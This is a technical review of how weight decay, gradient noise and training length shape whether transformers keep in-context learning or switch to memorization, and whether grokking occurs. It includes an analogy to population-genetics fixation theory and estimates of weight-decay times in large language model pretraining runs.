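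Earlier research had found that transformers store many facts in their MLP layers and mainly use attention to find and copy a matching example. Weight decay on the MLP layers therefore penalizes memorizing but has little effect on in-context learning. A selective penalty like this can lead a network to use a strategy it otherwise wouldn't. To use this deliberately, a developer has to know which parameters each strategy depends on, and this can differ between networks.

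Varying the network's width gave further evidence that in-context learning and memorization compete. Wider internal representations made in-context learning peak higher and fade more slowly. Yet extra width gave no consistent benefit on data that only in-context learning could solve, though it helped on data that only memorization could solve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the wider networks had more room for both strategies.

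### A hybrid that shares parts with its rival

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It learned 12,800 characters from prompts with two labelled drawings. Suppose that in training character X has label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. The researchers then asked for the label of X after different prompts:

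| Labels in the prompt | Copying from a matching drawing gives | Remembering gives |
|---|---|---|
| X = 24, Y = 25 (training) | 24 | 24 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0 | No usable answer |
| Y = 25, Z = 26 | No match | 24 |
| Y = 24, Z = 26 | No match | 24 |
| X = 25, Y = 24 | 25 | 24 |

The third and fourth prompts differ only in whether the number 24 appears. A network that only memorized labels would do equally well on both. At the end of training, the network chose correctly between the two labels in the fourth kind of prompt 98.7% of the time. In the third kind, where it had to produce the label unaided, it was right about 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among 12,800 labels.

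The final strategy is therefore a hybrid, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network's weights store which label belongs to a character, but the network can output that label only if it appears in the prompt. On prompts with swapped labels, such as the one in the last row, the network mostly output 25 at first, but eventually it almost always output 24.

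The in-weights test behind the 2023 results leaves out the correct label, so it cannot detect the hybrid. In-context learning faded under a very strong penalty while in-weights accuracy stayed at zero, but the network may have switched to the hybrid instead of losing both strategies. The small network also memorized without any MLP layers, so decay on MLP layers can't be a general remedy.

The two strategies share most of their mechanism, and the second layer hardly changes between them. In in-context learning, the first layer adds a record of the preceding drawing to each label, and the second layer finds the label whose drawing matches the query and copies it. In the hybrid, the first layer attends to the label itself, and the second layer picks the label that belongs to the query character.

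Singh and colleagues took copies of one network saved during training and replaced their second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Except for those from the very start, the copies behaved almost as before, including those that still relied on in-context learning. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state from a certain step, the network kept the strategy it had at that step, even with later versions of the second layer.

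The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. A new network made very slow progress on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so to rule this out they trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve. Its second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences, because later versions had become too specialized.

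The developing hybrid thus helps in-context learning to form and then displaces it. In-context learning does not seem to help the hybrid form. When the researchers blocked the first-layer connections that in-context learning needs, the hybrid still formed at about the usual time.

A network's earlier training affected whether in-context learning appeared. Singh and colleagues trained networks on hybrid-only data for a while, then switched them to the ordinary task. Only the networks switched early went through a period of in-context learning, but both early and late switchers ended with the hybrid.

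A small mathematical model captures the contest. In simplified form, its loss is

(E_context + μ) · E_hybrid + α · O

E_context and E_hybrid are the errors of the two strategies, and O is large if both have strong circuits in the first layer. The constant μ is a lasting disadvantage of in-context learning. If μ = 0, reducing either error to zero brings the loss to zero, so the network keeps whichever strategy it learns faster. If μ is positive, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. With μ = 0.1, in-context learning appeared first and later faded.

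According to the model, in-context learning should last if its disadvantage is removed. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting the exact drawing from the query into the prompt, making the match perfect, while leaving regularization unchanged. In-context learning then persisted in the small network instead of fading. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, although fading there is slow even with ordinary data.

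### A model in which regularization causes the fading

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, built a model in which the two strategies share nothing. The data are K random vectors, each with a label of +1 or −1. A prompt contains N labelled vectors, including an exact copy of the query x. The network's score for the label +1 is the sum of two parts:

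z = m(x) + w · Σ a_j ℓ_j

An MLP computes m(x) from the query alone, so it can only memorize. The sum is an average of the labels ℓ_j in the prompt, weighted by the attention a_j. This attention is proportional to e^(β x_j·x), where x_j·x is about 1 for the copy of the query and about 0 for the rest. With N = 100, the copy gets 1% of the attention at β = 0 and over 99% at β = 10. In-context learning therefore requires a large β to concentrate attention on the copy and a large w for the copy's label to affect the output.

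Once the network has learned to do this, its loss is approximately

r · e^(−w) + (λ_w/2) · w²

Here λ_w is the strength of an L2 penalty on w alone, and r is the average of e^(−m), where m is the memorizing part's score for the correct label. The value of r is 1 if that part has learned nothing and approaches 0 as memorizing nears completion.

Without a penalty, a larger w always lowers the loss, so w keeps growing and in-context learning does not fade. With a penalty, the best w is the one at which r · e^(−w) = λ_w · w. For λ_w = 0.001, this gives:

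| r | Best w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

In-context learning leaves little loss for memorization to remove, so it greatly slows memorization but doesn't stop it. As r falls, a large w helps less but is penalized just as much, so the penalty shrinks w. By the last row, the context has almost no influence, and the network is back to guessing on new vectors, whose labels it hasn't memorized.

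The best w depends only on r/λ_w, so if the penalty is ten times weaker, memorizing has to reduce r to a tenth of the value before w falls to the same level. If the network can memorize completely, in-context learning therefore eventually fades under any positive λ_w, later if λ_w is smaller, but doesn't fade if λ_w is zero. If something keeps r from falling below 0.01, w stays at 1.75 and the network continues to combine in-context learning with memorization.

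Nguyen and Reddy also explain why some networks never learn from context. The attention part learns only while the memorizing part still makes errors. If memorizing finishes first, no gradient remains to train the attention part. In a one-layer transformer with N = 100, the threshold was about 10,000 vectors. Just below it, at K = 9,666, they trained about 250 seeds, and some learned from context fairly early while others never did. They predicted from their theory that the threshold would grow as N^1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41.

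### Where the penalty falls

The two lines of work seem to contradict each other, since a penalty preserved in-context learning in the 12-layer transformer and destroyed it in the minimal model. The results are easier to reconcile when we separate them by the parameters that the penalty acts on:

| | No penalty | Penalty mainly on attention | Penalty on MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer, handwritten characters | Fades | Fades | Fades much less |
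| Minimal model, random vectors | Lasts | Fades | Not tested |

Both kinds of network lose in-context learning when the penalty applies mainly to the attention parameters. Similarly, Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer lost it only when they penalized the attention parameters more than the MLP parameters.

The outcome also depends on how completely the network memorizes. In the minimal model, the decay on the MLP was only 10⁻¹⁰, so memorization could continue until the context was nearly useless. A penalty on the whole transformer, or on its MLP layers, also limits memorization, so r stays high and the benefit of a large w still outweighs its penalty. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that such mixed effects of a single penalty may explain the puzzling results from 2023.

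The results still differ for training without a penalty, probably because the data differ. In the minimal model, the context always contains an exact copy of the query, so in-context learning can bring the loss as close to zero as memorizing can. With handwritten characters, the network usually has to match two different drawings. When Singh and colleagues used identical drawings in 2025, in-context learning lasted in their networks too. The strategies in the minimal model also share no parts, and their scores are added together, so progress in one does not directly damage the other.

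A single λ for the whole network can therefore protect the flexible strategy if memorizing depends on parameters that the decay shrinks, or remove it if memorizing is nearly complete and the flexible strategy adds to the penalty without being needed.

### Predicting the winner from data and training time

Later studies use related tasks with a fixed set of hidden rules. In one common version, each prompt shows inputs and outputs from a linear rule, and the network must predict the next output. A memorizing network identifies which of its training rules produced the prompt, while a generalizing network estimates the rule from the examples, so it can also handle rules that were not in its training set.

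In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training rules. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorizing them, though those trained on 16 to 128 first came close to the general method. Networks trained on 362 or more kept the general method to the end of the run. They attribute this to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. The general method is simpler, but memorizing fits the training rules better, and the better fit counts for more as training continues.

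Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a formula. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

g · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy. They fitted three numbers: g, a, and one that sets how heavily complexity counts. The odds then give each strategy's share in the network's predictions. For linear rules, the formula explained 97% of the variation in those predictions on average, and it did about as well on two other tasks.

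Setting the odds to even gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔC / (g · ΔL))^(1/(1−a))

Adding rules makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. If a were 0.5 and these changes doubled ΔC/ΔL, the switch would take four times as long. Wider MLP layers reduced the weight of complexity, so those networks memorized more readily. The formula has no term for weight decay, so it cannot predict the effect of changing λ.

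As with critical weight decay, an apparent threshold in the number of rules might only reflect how long the networks were trained. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many rules moved slowly toward memorizing. Carroll and colleagues' theory predicts an eventual switch for any finite number of rules, but they leave open why their networks did not switch.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two separate thresholds in networks that predicted the next symbol in sequences from K random processes. The lower threshold was at about K = 94. Below it, a network memorized without ever learning the full general method, while above it, a network learned the general method first and memorized later. This threshold depended on how fast the network learned the general circuit relative to the memorizing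 one. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization raised it about tenfold. Networks on both sides of the threshold eventually memorize, so the relative learning speeds determine only whether they learn the full general method first.

The algorithm the network ends up using seems to change only above a higher threshold, K₂, where the network apparently cannot store all the processes. As K approached K₂ from below, the general method lasted longer, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)². A delay that grows without limit as K approaches a finite value is better evidence that the final algorithm changes than a set of runs that all stop at the same step. This evidence still relies on extrapolation, because Gibson and colleagues could not train long enough to observe K₂ directly.

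The statistics of the training rules matter as well as their number. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general method is an early, simplified version of the memorizing one. In their account, a network first learns broad statistics of the rules, such as their mean and spread, which are enough for the general method. It then memorizes by learning finer statistics that distinguish this particular set of rules. They trained 12-layer transformers, each on 256 linear rules, and adjusted the rules to weaken or remove one finer statistic, the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Weakening it delayed memorizing, and the network trained without it used the general method throughout the run. Their theory predicts that this network would eventually memorize too, through still finer statistics, but much later.

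## Comparing fixation theory with the evidence from training

Circuits in a network compete for a share of the output, much as gene variants compete for a share of a population. If the two processes are similar enough, fixation theory should predict how often the less efficient circuit wins and how long the winner takes to displace the other circuit.

### Published links between evolution and gradient descent

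*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyzes training by mutation, in which a program randomly changes a network's weights and accepts or rejects each change based on how it affects the loss. As the mutations become very small, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with noise. The result holds for each network individually, so it does not depend on competition within a population.

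*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, describes an algorithm that tries N random changes at each step, where N is the population size, and keeps the best. For small steps, the chosen change approaches the gradient step as N grows, and a small N adds noise. With N = 20, the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 parameters to over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits in 800 steps. But Kucharavy and colleagues assume that Ns, the population size times the strength of selection, is much larger than 1, so their result does not cover weak selection.

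*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection and machine learning with the same general equation. It notes that SGD becomes more like sampling from a population as batches get smaller.

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, applied the comparison in the other direction. In their model, every individual meets a randomly chosen environment in each generation, much as SGD meets a random batch. Under strong selection and rare mutation, this has roughly the effect of a smaller population:

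N_eff ≈ N / (1 + V/f²)

Here f is the average fitness and V its variance across environments. If V equals f², the effective population is half as large. The extra noise also works against genotypes whose fitness varies a lot. In simulations with 128 individuals, it increased the proportion of generalists, which do fairly well everywhere, enough to change which type prevailed, although specialists had higher average fitness. The comparable case in training is batches that each come from a single source, since mixing sources within a batch would hide the differences between them.

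### Matching the terms

None of these papers relates weight decay to selection in a population with genetic drift. The following pairings are therefore an analogy, not an established result:

| Population genetics | Training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of a variant | Share of the output that a circuit produces |
| Selection coefficient s | λ times the difference in squared norm between the circuits |
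| Population size N | B/η, up to a constant |
| Fixation | One circuit produces all the output and the other has faded |

The pairing of N with B/η comes from comparing two formulas for long-run odds. Sella and Hirsh's odds are approximately e^(4Ns), and the odds for a noisy network with equal volumes are e^((U_M − U_G)/T_eff). If both solutions fit equally well, they differ only in their penalties. Substituting T_eff = ησ²/(2B) gives

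4Ns ↔ 2Bλ(ω_M − ω_G) / (ησ²)

Doubling λ should therefore change the odds as much as doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate.

The circuit-efficiency model of Varma and colleagues gives some support for the pairing of s with λ. Assume that both circuits produce the same logits on the training data, that κ = 2, and that the total output stays constant. Let P_G and P_M be the norms the two circuits need at full strength. Under gradient flow, the generalizing circuit's share x then follows

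dx/dt = s(x) · x(1 − x), with s(x) = 2λ(P_M² − P_G²) / (xP_M² + (1 − x)P_G²)

This is the equation for a variant under selection without genetic drift, except that the advantage, s, depends on how common the variant is. With norms of 1 and 2, s falls from 6λ when the generalizing circuit is rare to 1.5λ when it has almost taken over. The circuit's share rises from 1% to 99% in about 3.8 weight-decay times.

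Other values of κ correspond to the other games in fixation theory:

| κ | Corresponding game | Result without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Each type does better when rare | A lasting mixture |
| 2 | One type always does better | The more efficient circuit takes over |
| Above 2 | Each type does better when common | The winner depends on the starting shares |

With κ = 3 and the same norms, the generalizing circuit takes over only if its share starts above about 1.5%. In this case, gradient noise could determine which circuit the network ends up using by pushing the share across that threshold.

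### Smaller advantages and longer waits

Fixation theory predicts that waiting times rise as the advantage shrinks. The sweeps over λ support this, since the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ. However, the norm-based delay formula, which involves no competition, predicts the same.

The two theories predict opposite effects of a smaller norm difference. In fixation theory, the rise from 1% to 99% takes 3.8 weight-decay times when P_M² is 4 times P_G², but 48 when it is only 1.1 times P_G², because the advantage is smaller. The delay formula predicts a shorter wait when the norms are closer, because the delay increases with the logarithm of the norm ratio.

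In their norm-separation paper, Truong and colleagues measured delays for seven moduli, with seven seeds each. Three of them show the pattern:

| Modulus | V_mem / V_post | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 28.5 | 2,086 |
| 89 | 16.8 | 1,328 |
| 127 | 7.5 | 585 |

The delay fell as the norms came closer, which is the opposite of what fixation theory predicts. But a larger modulus also means more training pairs, about 8,060 at modulus 127 compared with 1,400 at modulus 53. Also, V_mem is the norm of a whole network, whatever its logits, whereas the advantage depends on the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logits.

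In Varma and colleagues' experiments, memorizing required a larger norm as the dataset grew, so more data should increase the generalizing circuit's advantage and shorten the delay before the network generalizes. Kataria's finding that generalization was faster with larger training fractions agrees with this. Overall, the evidence supports the predicted effect of λ but doesn't settle the predicted effect of the norm difference.

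### Noise and the wrong winner

In a small population, a worse variant has a better chance of taking over. If the analogy holds, smaller batches at fixed λ should lead more networks to end with the less efficient circuit. Suppose the two solutions occupy equal volumes and their difference in penalized loss is four times the effective temperature at a batch size of 512. With plain SGD, the long-run odds give:

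| Batch size | Difference divided by T_eff | Runs at the worse solution |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 256 | 2 | 12% |
| 128 | 1 | 27% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 38% |

The main sweeps cannot test this because none varied the batch size. Truong and colleagues kept it at 512 in the norm-separation paper, Ersoy and Wiesner at 64, and Kataria used all the data in every update. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) includes runs on modular multiplication with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024. It reports that aggressive tuning of the learning rate and batch size can suppress or delay grokking, but it deliberately focuses on settings where grokking persists, so it gives no rate of wrong winners.

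*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found that chance can affect individual outcomes. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on small modular-arithmetic tasks and repeated runs with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. This changed whether the network generalized in 49 of 300 cases, but the overall success rate did not detectably change. Fixation is also unpredictable in individual cases but has a stable overall rate.

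Rounding errors do not depend on B/η, however, so this result does not test the prediction about batch size, which remains untested. The runs also had a fixed length, so some of the changes may only mean that a network generalized just after the cutoff instead of just before it. Networks can also fail to generalize without gradient noise. In Lin and Wang's same-parity task, most networks had not generalized after 10,000 epochs, although every update used all the data.

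### How widely waiting times scatter

For a neutral mutant, the time to fixation has a standard deviation of 54% of its mean, compared with about 100% for the waiting time of a single random escape over a barrier. Under strong selection, the standard deviation is about 1.8/s generations. This is 21% of the mean when N = 1000 and s = 0.01, and about 10% when Ns = 1000.

The modular-arithmetic experiments give these spreads in the time to generalize:

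| Runs | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, λ from 0.1 to 1 | 10% to 18% |
| Truong and colleagues, λ = 2, three successful runs of ten | 25% |
| Truong and colleagues, η = 0.001 | 9% |
| Truong and colleagues, η = 0.0005 | 38% |
| Truong and colleagues, η = 0.0001, four successful runs of five | 18% |
| Kataria, ten configurations with five seeds each | Median 8%, maximum 18% |

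If a population showed spreads of 10% to 18%, its Ns would be between about 20 and 1,000, far above the range for weak selection. Gradient noise probably accounts for even less of the spread than this comparison suggests, because the seeds also change the starting parameters or the training examples. Kataria's runs had no sampling noise and still varied by a median of 8%.

The norm also fell at a similar rate in each of the ten runs where Truong and colleagues examined it most closely, with a spread of about 5%. They report less than 0.05% because they divided by the fraction of the norm that remains after each step, not the fraction lost. But in their later first-passage paper, the fitted rate varied by 32% across 13 seeds.

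These results contradict the idea that random change dominates the wait, at least at the usual settings. The effect of the learning rate is also hard to reconcile with the analogy. A lower learning rate corresponds to a larger population, which should reduce the spread, but halving the rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 raised the spread from 9% to 38%. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only five seeds. The 18% at the lowest learning rate is probably too low because it leaves out the run that had not generalized.

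### Flat solutions under high noise

By analogy with survival of the flattest at high mutation rates, strong gradient noise should favour flat solutions even if sharper ones have a lower penalized loss.

In modular arithmetic, the solution that generalizes seems to be the sharper one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the volume of the region around a network's parameters and found that it shrank steadily during grokking with 30%, 31% and about 33% of the table as training data. The volume hardly changed when networks that classify handwritten digits trained for longer. Acharya and Dhakal's curvature measurements also suggest that the Fourier solution is sharp.

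At ordinary noise levels, these networks move from a flatter solution to a sharper one, which contradicts the broad claim that SGD always ends up in flat regions. There may still be a noise level above which they end up in the flatter solution. If so, raising η/B far enough should turn a generalizing network back into a memorizing one, even though people usually hope that flat solutions will generalize better.

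Kucharavy and colleagues compared networks trained on handwritten digits with batches of 4 and with batches of 128. The small-batch networks ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape and were more robust to corrupted images, but they did not generalize better to digits left out of training. Only the small-batch networks used dropout, so batch size alone may not explain the difference.

This prediction also reveals an ambiguity in the mapping from biology to SGD. Survival of the flattest depends on the mutation rate, which in biology can vary independently of population size. In SGD, η/B has to stand for both quantities, because the same noise disturbs the parameters and determines the relative odds of the solutions.

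### A sweep over all three settings

The analogy makes a prediction that researchers could test by changing λ, η and B together. Which circuit wins should depend on λB/η, and how long it takes should depend mainly on ηλ. With plain SGD, four settings would separate the two:

| Setting | η | λ | B | λB/η | Weight-decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 128 | 1.28 | 10,000 steps |
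| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 64 | 1.28 | 20,000 steps |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 64 | 0.64 | 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 64 | 2.56 | 10,000 steps |

Settings 1 and 2 should produce the same proportion of wrong winners, but setting 2 should take about twice as many steps. Settings 1, 3 and 4 should take about the same number of steps, with the most wrong winners in setting 3 and the fewest in setting 4. If weight decay instead moves every network steadily toward the more efficient circuit, the proportion of wrong winners should be the same in all four settings.

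Each setting needs some runs that start from a memorizing network and some that start from a generalizing one, to rule out the possibility that training stopped too early. Distinguishing a success rate of 2% from one of 12% would take about 100 runs per setting. Ootani estimates that a success rate based on ten seeds is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points, and found that three striking conclusions from single runs did not hold with more seeds.

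The same runs could test two of the other predictions. Restarting one saved network with different batch orders would show how much of the scatter comes from gradient noise. Raising η/B further at fixed λ, while measuring the volume around both solutions, would show whether networks eventually end up at flat solutions. Testing the effect of the norm difference requires a separate comparison that varies the amount of training data and keeps λ, η and B fixed.

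### Where the analogy breaks

Fixation theory describes populations, in which most new variants disappear by chance while they are rare, even if they are advantageous. Training changes a single network, and a circuit's share of that network's output is continuous, so there is no last copy to lose. If generalizing circuits faced the same early risk, most networks would never generalize, but all 40 runs with λ from 0.1 to 1 in the norm-separation paper generalized.

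Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, but a gradient points toward lower loss and can build a useful circuit from many small coordinated changes. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes earlier work on parity tasks in which networks trained with large batches generalized mostly by amplifying information already present in the first gradient, with little random search. Truong and colleagues found signs of similar hidden progress in modular addition. Before the networks generalized, only 10% to 16% of the strength of their output pattern lay outside the frequencies they used at the end, compared with the 78% to 92% expected for a random lookup table.

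Each copy of a gene can be only one variant, so variants exclude each other, whereas circuits can share parameters and work better together. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, the network could not add. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three. More frequencies also survive when embeddings are larger. Memorizing and generalizing circuits may likewise coexist indefinitely, as they do in the circuit-efficiency model when κ is below 2.

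Loss is also less permanent for a circuit than for a genetic variant, which can return only through a new mutation. Ding and colleagues almost or entirely removed certain frequencies, and training revived some of them. The closest parallel to extinction in training is stochastic collapse, which SGD cannot undo.

Fixation cannot reverse in a population without new mutations, but some networks that learn the general rule later lose it. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the training step at which this loss began varied somewhat between seeds.

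### The chance of winning and the time to win

Despite these differences, the distinction between fixation probability and fixation time helps in interpreting training experiments. A harmful mutant that fixes does so as fast, on average, as one that is advantageous by the same amount, so the speed of successful takeovers is a poor guide to how likely they are. For instance, the average time at λ = 2 in the norm-separation paper leaves out the seven of ten networks that had not generalized by the cutoff. A change that lets more slow runs succeed could raise the average, as in stochastic slowdown.

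The comparison of advantage with noise also applies to neural networks, since it follows from the odds formula and doesn't depend on biology. The same λ can be decisive when batches are large and the learning rate is low, but hardly matter when gradient noise is strong. The narrow scatter in the modular-arithmetic runs suggests that weight decay outweighs noise there. If so, the noise-free equation describes those networks better. In that equation, λ controls how quickly a circuit wins, while the circuits' norms, κ and sometimes the starting shares determine which one wins.

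## Whether large language models train long enough for weight decay to decide

In the small networks that learned modular arithmetic, weight decay usually took one to ten weight-decay times to produce the general rule. Developers of language models use a smaller λ and a lower learning rate, so each weight-decay time takes many more steps, but they also train for much longer.

### Weight-decay times in published runs

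Suppose η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. The weight-decay time is then about 33,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate lasts three weight-decay times. Developers lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay, because the usual form of AdamW multiplies λ by η. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, it averages 55% of the peak, and the same run lasts about 1.7 weight-decay times.

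The largest runs have far more steps. The settings in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, imply a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the 7-billion-parameter model. That model trained for about 1.4 million steps, or 42 weight-decay times at the peak rate if λ was 0.1. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run in which the institute still used 0.1 but exempted the embeddings, the normalization weights and the output layer.

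Some reports give enough of the schedule to add up the decay over a whole run. They include *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from NVIDIA, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For comparison, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a research run that stopped after 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With λ = 0.1 throughout, the totals are:

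| Run | Peak η | Steps | Weight-decay time at peak η | Weight-decay times in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 0.00045 | 993,000 | 22,000 steps | 39 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 0.0006 | 656,000 | 17,000 steps | 23 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 0.00025 | 795,000 | 40,000 steps | 16 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 0.00026 | 447,000 | 38,000 steps | 9 |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 1 billion parameters | 0.0004 | 48,000 | 25,000 steps | 1.9 |

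The Olmo figure assumes that λ was 0.1, and the Ultra figure assumes the same λ and batch size as for Super. A rougher estimate for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives about seven weight-decay times. DeepSeek used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and the estimate assumes that Muon's weight decay also scales with the learning rate.

Large pretraining runs therefore last long enough for weight decay to have a substantial effect, but are much shorter than the hundred or more weight-decay times after which one of Verma's networks lost the general rule. Shorter research runs may end before decay has had much effect, so they could fail to show a change that happens in full-sized models.

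### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that AdamW's update has the form of a moving average:

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)·θ_(t−1) + ηλ·q_t, where q_t = −(1/λ) · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The weights at any moment are an average of the past q values, and recent ones count most. An update from one weight-decay time ago counts 37% as much as the latest, and one from three weight-decay times ago counts 5%. After 39 weight-decay times, the random starting values directly contribute only about one part in 10¹⁷.

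The network's early history can still matter. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the moving-average view ignores how each update depends on the earlier weights. If a circuit formed early and still lowers the loss, new gradients keep renewing it. Decay removes only what training has stopped renewing, so if two algorithms fit equally well, a long run can preserve the one the network settled on early.

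Wang and Aitchison also proved a result about networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. Two training runs of such a network compute the same function at every step if they have the same ηλ throughout and the same ratio of learning rate to starting weight size (with ε adjusted to match). The overall size of the weights cannot make one function better than another, because shrinking all the weights lowers the penalty without changing any output. Weight decay then mainly sets how many past updates the average includes. Stronger decay shortens the average and lets through more gradient noise. Normalization layers give much of a language model roughly this property, so the circuit-efficiency argument is less certain there than in networks without them.

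### Rules for choosing λ

Wang and Aitchison found that the best averaging time, measured in epochs, changed little with dataset size. The weight decay coefficient λ should therefore be inversely proportional to dataset size when batch size and learning rate are fixed. They tested this on image classifiers and on a 124-million-parameter language model, trained for about four epochs on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text collection.

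Bergsma and colleagues measured the best averaging time as a fraction of the run, B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size and D the total amount of data, both in tokens, η is the peak learning rate, and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Its inverse is the number of weight-decay times in the run at the peak learning rate. The best fraction was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, the best run lasts about five weight-decay times at the peak rate. Since their learning rate fell linearly to zero, the actual decay was about half what it would have been at a constant peak rate.

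Other rules differ on how λ should change with longer training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) scales ηλ as 1/T, so every run lasts the same number of weight-decay times. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combines two earlier fits, but does not establish that this combination is best. Under the combined fits, doubling the data gives about 1.4 times as many weight-decay times. In an experiment with fixed settings, doubling the length of a run doubles the total decay, but under either of these rules it does not.

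The rules agree better on batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best λ is proportional to B at a fixed learning rate, while *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) scales both η and λ with the square root of B. Both rules keep the decay per token constant. The Olmo-core run instead scaled η with the square root of B and left λ at 0.1, so the decay per token fell by a factor of about 4.9 as its batches grew from 1 to 24 million tokens.

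All these rules are meant to achieve a low loss, but the loss may be a poor indicator of which algorithm the model uses. For a model with 610 million parameters, tuning λ lowered the held-out loss from 2.923 to 2.891 at the largest batch size and made no difference at the best batch size. A developer could probably change λ moderately without raising the loss much, but could not tell from the loss whether the model had switched to another algorithm. The default λ may not give the lowest loss either, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best λ was sometimes higher than 0.1.

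### How pretraining differs from grokking tasks

A language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, whereas a network in a grokking experiment trains on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. Memorizing a passage that never recurs doesn't lower the model's loss on later text, so gradients don't reinforce the memory and weight decay gradually removes it. Learning a general pattern helps predict the very next batch, so it has an immediate advantage even if it takes at least as much weight norm as memorizing. The competition in grokking tasks, where a memorizing circuit and a general one both fit the same repeated examples, can arise in pretraining for text that recurs often. It can also arise between two general algorithms that give the same answers on nearly all the text.

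In pretraining, the loss also never reaches zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every next word with certainty. The theory of slow drift assumes a loss gradient of zero, which a language model never reaches, so weight decay acts against the gradient throughout training. Drift remains plausible only along directions that hardly change the model's predictions. Elsewhere, one algorithm usually fits slightly better than another, and λ can then affect which has the lower total of loss and penalty. Gradient noise also persists, so it could still move the model from one solution to another.

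A language model also learns many skills at once. Decay shrinks all the parameters it covers at the same relative rate, but gradients reinforce a circuit only when the training data require it. In the Nemotron 3 Super run, one weight-decay time at the peak rate covers about 560 billion tokens, so the circuit for a skill needed once in a billion tokens has about 560 chances to be reinforced in that time. If these are too few to offset the decay, the circuit will shrink, and a longer run will not restore it. λ might therefore change the outcome for rare skills, while it changes only the timing for common ones. No experiment has tested this directly, but it suggests that a large model does not switch from memorizing to generalizing at a single moment.

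### Delayed generalization at larger scale

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to language than modular arithmetic is. They trained eight-layer transformers, similar in design to the language model GPT-2, on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They then tested whether the network could work out other conclusions without writing down the intermediate step.

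With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the weight-decay time was 100,000 steps. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions right. It became nearly perfect on them after about 50 times as many steps, or roughly seven weight-decay times. Within the range tested, stronger weight decay made the network adopt the general method sooner.

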